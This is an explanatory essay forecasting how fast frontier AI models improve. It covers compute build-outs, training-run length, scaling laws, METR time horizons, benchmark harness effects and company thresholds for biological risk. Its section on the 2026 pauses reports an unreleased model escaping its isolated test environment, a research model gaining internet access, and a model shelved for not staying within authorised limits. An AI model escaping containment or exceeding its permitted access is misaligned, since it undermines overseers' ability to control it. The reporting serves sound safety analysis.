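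Nvidia plans its next platform, Feynman, for 2028. 聯合新聞網 reports that Nvidia's materials suppliers now face a major change about every year and a half, when they might once have had three years. These intervals happen to match the short and long ends of the range usually quoted for a turn of the crank. But developers don't need a new chip for every model, and OpenAI made its eight main releases from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra before Nvidia had completed one full quarter of Vera Rubin production shipments.

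Better chips do allow more computing from the same power supply. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Those records have grown by factors of 3.3 and 2.3 a year, so computing per watt at the record sites has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

### Experiments, training and testing

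Before a developer commits a whole data centre to one run, its researchers try new methods on small models and check whether the gains persist as compute increases. Developers don't publish how long this testing usually takes. Some of it continues all the time on chips that the big run isn't using, and the results may be used in the next model or the one after.

The pre-training run itself has a natural maximum length, because waiting has advantages. A developer who starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose it wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. If the run lasts L years and methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful training is proportional to

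L × e^(−gL)

A longer training run gives more time to train but uses older hardware and algorithms. The product of training time and technology level is largest when the run's length, L, equals 1/g, where g is the continuous yearly rate at which the technology improves. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Adding the natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 gives a g of 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's published estimate is the same, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 14 months.

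Most runs have been shorter. Around 2024, large ones often took up to 90 days, and Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 40% a year since 2020. At that rate, large runs would last about seven months at the end of 2026 and reach the limit around May 2027. The limit is approximate, partly because developers can add newly delivered chips to a run in progress.

The length of a run also depends on the number of chips. It equals the total compute divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each and the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice. The table applies this to a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to continue OpenAI's old hundredfold pattern. Capacity is in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. The calculation assumes the run achieves 30% of that speed and uses the whole site.

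| Site and date | H100 equivalents | Days for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 386 |
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | 250,000 | 154 |
| Stargate Abilene, May 2026 | 510,000 | 76 |
| Colossus 2, July 2026 (projected) | 1,100,000 | 35 |

In 2024, a training run with a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have taken more than a year at the largest site. By mid-2026, OpenAI could in principle have done it in eleven weeks at Abilene. The timing of a compute-based turn of the crank therefore depends heavily on when new data centers open.

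Post-training, safety testing and release come last. They often overlap because testers find problems that the developer corrects with more training. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and refinement. OpenAI's main releases in 2026 came about eight weeks apart, so those models can't all have had seven months of this work unless it overlapped from one model to the next. A staged release, in which selected customers get a model first, lets some of the testing continue after launch.

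### Why the stages take longer than the interval

| Stage | Time | Basis | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money | A few months | Anthropic's plan, as Epoch AI describes it | Lenders pay for chips as they arrive |
| Building to one gigawatt | 12–43 months | Epoch AI | Early buildings work while builders finish the rest |
| Putting new chips to work | About 1 month after delivery | Tom's Hardware, on Vera Rubin | One batch at a time |
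| Small experiments | No published figure | | With every other stage |
| Pre-training | About 3 months in 2024, up to about 9 | Epoch AI's trend and limit | New chips can join partway through |
| Post-training, testing and release | 7 months | GPT-4 | With work on the next model |

If funding takes three months, construction two years, installation one month, pre-training seven months and everything after it another seven, a generation takes 42 months in total. That is more than three times the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6, so a developer releasing generations at that interval would have about three in progress at any time. While customers use one model, engineers may be training its successor and builders may be working on the data centre for the one after that. In practice the generations are less distinct, because one data centre serves several models.

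This overlap affects how quickly a disruption shows up. A shortage of power or money in 2026 may not affect releases until 2028, because the data centres for 2027 are already well advanced, but a halt to training can delay the next release within weeks. The overlap also lets outsiders see some of the preparations early. Satellites can photograph the sites where companies will train the models of 2028, though nobody outside those companies knows what the models will be like.

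### Several releases from one large run

Pre-training ends with a saved set of parameters, and the developer can start post-training from a copy of it as often as it likes. It might first train a copy to follow instructions and write software, and release the result. A few months later it can return to the same saved model, or continue from its latest release, with harder tasks, better ways of scoring the answers or more reinforcement learning. It can then release a clearly better model without repeating the expensive pre-training run. None of this requires a new data centre, so these releases can come much closer together than large pre-training runs. However, developers seldom disclose which releases share a pre-trained model, and outsiders can't tell from version numbers.

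A forecast that counts only large runs will miss the gains between them. Suppose a dangerous ability lies 12 points above today's best model on some scale, a new pre-trained model arrives every 18 months and adds 10 points, and post-training adds another 14 points over the same 18 months. Someone who counts only large runs will expect the ability in three years, with the second run. If post-training gains are steady, a model will reach it after about 15 months, before the first new pre-trained model arrives. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is real. Three-quarters of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra came in updates before the version number reached 6.

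How fast post-training can keep improving models depends partly on hardware. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute too, and a developer that already devotes a large share of its chips to it can expand it much further only by getting more chips.

### AI help with research

AI systems already do part of the research that goes into their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which people still supervised. It also found no sustained twofold acceleration.

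The two findings fit together. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 26%, even infinitely fast AI would speed up the work by a factor of only 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. To double the overall speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74% and any extra work that researchers take on with the time they save, so 1.35 is not a strict ceiling. Still, it shows why AI can do a large share of the work without greatly increasing the overall speed.

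Faster research also does little to speed up building data centers and supplying them with power. If research took up all of a 13-month interval, making it 1.35 times as fast would shorten the interval to a little under 10 months. If half the interval was spent waiting for hardware and training runs, it would shrink only to about 11 months. Faster research might shorten the training runs too. If algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, the best length for a run would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8, because a developer would lose more by committing to old methods.

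The effect could be bigger if the help compounds, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Cunningham and others discussed such feedback loops in a September 2026 paper. But compounding has little time to affect a danger only one or two turns away. Suppose the next turn takes 13 months and the resulting model makes the whole process 20% faster. Two turns then take about 24 months instead of 26. If the model doubles the speed, they take 19.5 months. Compounding matters far more to a forecast of five or six turns, and it would matter sooner if one generation were enough to automate most of the research.

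### Power, memory and money

The sites under construction suggest a lull in record-breaking data centres in 2027. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected nobody to open a data centre with meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Capacity should then return to trend around the end of 2027, when Epoch AI expects a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100 equivalents and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million, more than three times the capacity of Colossus 2. The lull need not slow the arrival of new models, because a company can fill an existing site with better chips, train for longer or link several sites, although linking whole campuses was still uncommon.

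The power of the largest AI site seems likely to grow more slowly than it has so far. The largest in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3,600 megawatts by then. Very large sites take years to build, so a site that Epoch AI doesn't track is unlikely to close much of that gap.

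Memory is scarce enough for Nvidia to reserve it years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026, and it attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. These contracts secure supply for Nvidia's customers, but they also show that Nvidia doesn't expect to find enough memory at short notice.

Opinions differ on whether money is a limit. At a panel hosted by The Information, executives from three cloud companies discussed the view that capital has become the main bottleneck. Their companies have to raise that capital, so they have a stake in the question. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic had support from Broadcom and Google, which both gain from the project and agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if the payments stop. Lenders charged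 5.75% on the largest portion of the chip debt that had Broadcom's support, and 8.5% on a smaller portion that did not. So investors will take the risk for a higher interest rate, but the approach depends on suppliers with good credit.

The sums are now large even for the biggest technology companies. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. In June it calculated that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, further growth in investment depends on borrowing, savings or new shareholders. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that developers also have to buy computing capacity before they know how much their customers will use. Anthropic's popularity, for example, had left paying customers with usage limits and outages. Chips that serve customers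 are not available for training, so commercial success can delay the next model, although the revenue also pays for the one after it.

Longer waits for construction could slow the growth of compute for years. In Epoch AI's analysis, which uses figures from mid-2025, OpenAI's stock of compute grows 2.2-fold a year, fast enough to give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer waits moves the date to about 2035, though Epoch AI says the effect on waiting times could be much smaller than its main estimate. It also expected developers to keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, which they can't do indefinitely because the share can't exceed 100%.

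The limit on how long training runs can last also affects the interval. If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth falls to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stop getting longer, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. A tenfold turn would then take 22 months instead of 17, and a hundredfold turn 43 months instead of 34.

### The pauses of 2026

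*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning for models intended for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer and halted outside cyber evaluations.

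OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems and fixed the weaknesses they found. In late September, the press reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

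These events have had little visible effect on the interval so far. OpenAI's next main release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came about three weeks later than the company's recent average gap would suggest, but GPT-5.6 Sol had taken slightly longer, before any of these pauses. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days altogether, around 6% of a 13-month generation. Construction also continued, so a short halt to training need not delay all later models.

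A lasting change in working methods could matter more. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has barred internet access during frontier-model training. This may slow training on tasks that depend on live websites, although the company can build substitutes. Pauses could also last longer if a future model fails its tests and nobody quickly finds out why. A forecaster can allow for this by adding a few months to the late end of the range.

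### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He argues that reinforcement learning began as such a small part of training that developers could increase it tenfold, and then tenfold again, with little effect on the total bill. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget several times larger. Companies also improved results by letting models work longer on each question, but that adds to the cost of every use. If Ord is right, part of the fast progress since 2024 was a one-off gain, and the pace should fall back towards what new hardware alone can support.

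One reply is that progress doesn't depend only on compute. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, developers will get more from the same chips, and AI help with research could raise that rate. Developers have also found new sources of progress before, such as reinforcement learning, which they turned to after larger pre-training runs began to disappoint. The slowdown was not yet visible in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's score fell almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend line.

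The reply is reasonable but doesn't refute Ord, whose forecast only starts in 2027. That year will be a poor test of his explanation, because a lull in new record-sized sites could slow progress even if his explanation is wrong. Models trained at Cedar Rapids and Hyperion should be a better test. If those sites open on schedule and their models still fall well below the old trend, a hardware shortage will be a much less likely explanation.

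## Estimating what one generation adds

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with a 50% success rate rose about 61-fold, while their skill at predicting the next piece of text hardly changed. Schmidt's "two, three or four", which he didn't tie to a particular test, is far from both results.

Even a single test can yield two very different improvement factors, both correct. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The best score was 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for Astra in September. The score rose 125-fold, while the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 99.5 points to 37.3, a factor of 2.7.

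### Scaling laws

The oldest unit is prediction error. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that was always certain and right would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this quantity log-perplexity.

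Kaplan and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law when model size, data or compute grows. As *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts, later researchers got a better fit by adding a constant for the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the result as

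L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is the floor, A sets the scale and α is the exponent, which is small for language models. Suppose that α is 0.05, the floor is 0.50 and today's loss is 0.90. (These values are only for illustration.) A tenfold turn of the crank then works like this:

1. The excess over the floor is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.
2. Ten times the compute multiplies the excess by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891.
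3. The new excess is 0.356, so the new loss is 0.856.

Ten times the compute has cut the total loss by about 5%. A second tenfold step brings it to 0.818. Halving the excess would take about a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2^20.

The predicted loss depends as much on the floor as on the exponent. If the floor were 0.70 instead of 0.50, the first step would lower the loss only to 0.878. Nobody knows the true floor for real text or code. The exponent can also change from one range of model sizes to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local fit to data rather than a universal theorem.

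In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the right token was 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, and more than 45% for the newest models.

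Pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a bend in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. These slopes measure yearly progress from both better algorithms and more compute, so they are not scaling-law exponents. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running investments in research and compute, and in smaller part to automation.

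Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), though he notes that the sample of code is small. He also passes on a concern that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects any error measured per token. That change came in 2024, too early to produce a bend in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress and made the bend look sharper than it was.

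### From error to skills

Forecasters cannot tell from a falling loss when a model will gain a particular skill. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) describes large models as having predictable loss but unpredictable specific capabilities. Later that year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected examples of skills that larger models had and smaller ones lacked. It called them emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

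Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is the reliability per step raised to the fiftieth power:

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing all 50 |
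|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A gradual improvement in each step appears as a leap in the result. Someone who measured the steps would have seen it coming.

This explains many jumps well, but it is less helpful for predicting dangerous capabilities. A person who needs the whole job done gets little from a model that reliably fails at step 30, so the all-or-nothing score is often the relevant one. To predict that score from the steps, a forecaster has to know what the steps are and how often models fail at each. A forecast about danger also concerns one task, or at most a few. Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that average scores over many tasks followed compute fairly well, while scores on individual tasks were much harder to predict.

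In OpenAI's more recent work, it was still not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Pachocki. OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that model began producing what he calls "groundbreaking results". He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

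The loss would take about five months to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the pace since February 2026, but 2.7 years at the earlier pace, so the date is uncertain. Even if we could forecast the loss perfectly, we wouldn't know whether the new skills had anything to do with pathogens or software flaws. Skills can also improve without any fall in loss. Reasoning, for example, greatly improves ability but doesn't lower the loss OpenAI measures.

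### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit closer to practical work, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike the ECI, whose zero is arbitrary, the time horizon has a natural scale, because two hours of human work is twice as much as one.

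METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to successes and failures against the (logarithm of) human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. With h at 16 hours and β at 1, a model has an 80% chance on a four-hour task and a one-in-three chance on a 32-hour task. A forecaster who requires 80% reliability would then use a horizon only a quarter as long. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, points out that the 80% version of METR's chart keeps the same exponential shape, so stricter reliability delays a milestone without changing the trend.

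A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length and doesn't hold for each one. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

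METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January using a larger set of tasks. The first five values below come from those estimates, and the value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Fox. METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
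| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had modestly inflated its estimates for recent models, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat high.

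The horizon's doubling time depends on where one starts measuring. It is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a reasonable central figure for recent years. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to that level in 2024.

METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with these tasks. The best models now succeed at nearly everything in the set, so the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of very long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Fox calls the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 likely noisy for a similar reason. In a note on the method that METR (2026) published in January, a METR researcher insists that readers take the error bars literally.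 At the time, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than 20.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's original set, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes, 26 times as long. On METR's improved set, GPT-5's horizon is 61 times as long as GPT-4's. The number of doublings changes less, from 4.7 to 5.9, so counting doublings is better for forecasting than quoting factors.

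Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons without METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. About three of the six doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 fell in that easier range, which makes the gain from that generation look bigger than it was. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to METR's straight line, so recent doublings are more comparable with one another.

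### Doublings in one turn

The number of doublings per generation is the time between generations divided by the doubling time, and the growth factor is two raised to that number.

| Interval | Doublings at 4 months | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 196 days | Growth at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 3.25 | 9.5 times | 4 times | 22 times |
| 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times | 7 times | 71 times |
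| 36 months | 9 | 512 times | 48 times | About 5,100 times |

Schmidt's upper factor of four matches the estimate for a short turn at the slowest rate. At the four-month doubling pace, even the shortest turn gives more than twice that factor. The difference between 18 and 36 months is much larger than "18 months to three years" suggests, because the longer turn contains twice as many doublings, which squares the growth factor.

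If a 16-hour horizon doubles every four months, it reaches 152 hours, or nearly four working weeks, after a 13-month turn. It reaches about nine working weeks after an 18-month turn and roughly four working years after a 36-month turn. The last figure deserves little trust because it assumes that the present pace continues for three years, despite the slowdown that Ord expects to begin in 2027. METR's 228 tasks could not have confirmed even the 152-hour figure.

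A different measure provides a rough check on the 13-month figure. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 ECI points more than GPT-5, which would be 3.2 doublings, close to the table's 3.25. The two methods are not independent, since the rule comes from models that METR had already tested. Still, a bit more than three doublings is a fair estimate of what the latest numbered generation added on benchmarks of this kind.

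These tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The number of doublings is therefore easier to apply to another field than the number of hours.

### Gains between version numbers

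Most of the rise in horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from models released between them. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, little more than GPT-4's. OpenAI then turned to reasoning models, and by April 2025 its o3 had reached two hours. That made up five of the six doublings, and GPT-5 added less than one more.

Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On his reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

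The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months, which is less than half the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 7.8%. All three scores come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It gives every developer's model the same plain interface and leaves the model to select which notes to keep from one move to the next.

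Press reports compare GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 99.9% with ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that switching on both features also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Astra's score also depends on how much it reasons, ranging from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort settings on the Standard harness.

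So an existing model can become considerably more capable without any new training. A developer or customer may take it past a threshold by improving the software around it (the harness), without waiting for a new generation. A better harness may also account for part of an apparent leap between generations, and only comparing the models under the same conditions can separate its effect from that of the new model.

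### Benchmarks and real work

All these gains were measured on tests, and Naam argues that practical ability is much lower and grows more slowly. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

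METR's own results support part of this. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve vague goals and other people. AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's set, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer tests, which include longer and more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

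The gap Naam finds is real, but probably smaller than it seems. METR's human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. Someone who knows the code well may need as little as a tenth of the time, and OpenAI's and Google's staff presumably know theirs. Dividing by ten reduces the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about 3 and 4. At four months per doubling, a gap of 33 times equals about 20 months of progress, while a gap of 3 or 4 equals seven or eight months. Employees are also likely to give models harder work as they improve, which would keep the success rate down even while ability rises. Naam adjusts for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but it is harder to adjust for this change in the tasks.

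Judgment has also improved, from a low base. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is difficult to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The best evidence that benchmark gains carry over into real work comes from inside Anthropic, and it is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. According to a summary in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training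 compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI help with research. If that is correct, the models are doing useful work on a large scale.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, but the estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a job would have taken without the model. Naam notes that some of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Doubling the industry trend of 14 ECI points a year on this basis would be premature.

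A forecaster can allow for the disagreement by considering how quickly people can tell whether an attempt at the task worked. Reinforcement learning needs that feedback, and the largest gains have come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer immediately. Where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, training is harder and benchmark trends are a less reliable guide. Software can usually be tested within seconds, while a biological experiment can take days, so one new generation of models may well add more to cyber capabilities than to practical biological ones.

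## Counting the turns to a biological threshold

As of December 2026, AI models could be zero, one or several turns of the crank away from being dangerous in biology, depending on the threshold. A model matched top virologists on a written test in April 2025. But no published trial had shown a model helping many more beginners complete the laboratory work, and in September 2026 Anthropic judged that its best models could not stand in for the world's leading experts on new weapons.

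### Beginners with known agents, experts with new ones

OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds on whether a model can help people with little training make an existing biological weapon or help experts develop a new one, rather than on a price like Schmidt's $100 million.

OpenAI sets these levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could give beginners who have had some basic training in the field real help in making a biological or chemical threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job through connected equipment without a person.

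Anthropic first used AI Safety Levels (ASL), each of which refers both to a capability and to the safeguards it requires. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, from early 2025, Amodei described an ASL-3 model as one that could let an unskilled person do things that otherwise take a PhD in virology. He thought that, without safeguards, this would raise the number of people able to cause such destruction from the tens of thousands to the tens of millions. In 2026 Anthropic switched to the names CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones.

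| Company | Beginners, known agents | Experts, new agents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Critical |
| Anthropic, until early 2026 | ASL-3 | ASL-4 |
| Anthropic, from 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2 |

The levels in each column match only roughly. Neither scheme has a separate level for trained people who work with known agents, although they need less help than anyone else and a model could make a difference to them first.

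Even a single threshold's definition can change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of Anthropic's policies, shows that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. The change appears in Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls it a clarification, but replacing top specialists seems harder than helping a team that already has experts. Someone who said in early 2026 that CB-2 was one turn away may now have to say it is more than one, though the models haven't changed.

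### Forecasts and their outcomes

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether models could supply the specialised knowledge behind a biological weapon. They found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without appropriate safeguards, models would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

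He didn't count generations, but his testimony includes the growth rates needed to do so. He put the growth in the number of chips per model at two- to fivefold a year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, which is a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these give growth in effective compute of between 5.7-fold and 20-fold a year:

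- At the slow rate for two years, 5.7² = 32, or 1.5 tenfold steps.
- At the fast rate for three years, 20³ = 8,000, or 3.9 tenfold steps.

So the forecast allowed for one and a half to four tenfold turns of the crank. Counting by version number, Anthropic released three new generations of Claude in those three years, while OpenAI released only one new generation of its models.

Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei's testimony. In April 2026, 33 months after the testimony, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. By the company's own thresholds, Amodei's timing was good. His exact claim is harder to judge because nobody has shown that a model can supply every missing step. The absence of an attack doesn't count against him, since his forecast applied only if safeguards were missing, and the companies have added safeguards.

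OpenAI's forecast was much shorter. In April 2025 it said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and on 18 June it said it expected upcoming models to reach High. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach that level, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025). In the original interview, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), he said the safeguards would need something like "near perfection".

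About a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other software, and treated it as High. GPT-5 came out three weeks after that, so OpenAI's models went from GPT-4 to a High classification in less than one turn, counting by whole version numbers.

This forecast was accurate but not difficult, because OpenAI decides for itself when a model counts as High and presumably was already testing the July model in June. Amodei had a similar advantage when he said of ASL-3 at the Council on Foreign Relations that "we may actually hit that this year". Outsiders should take a company seriously when it talks about "the next model", because that model may already exist.

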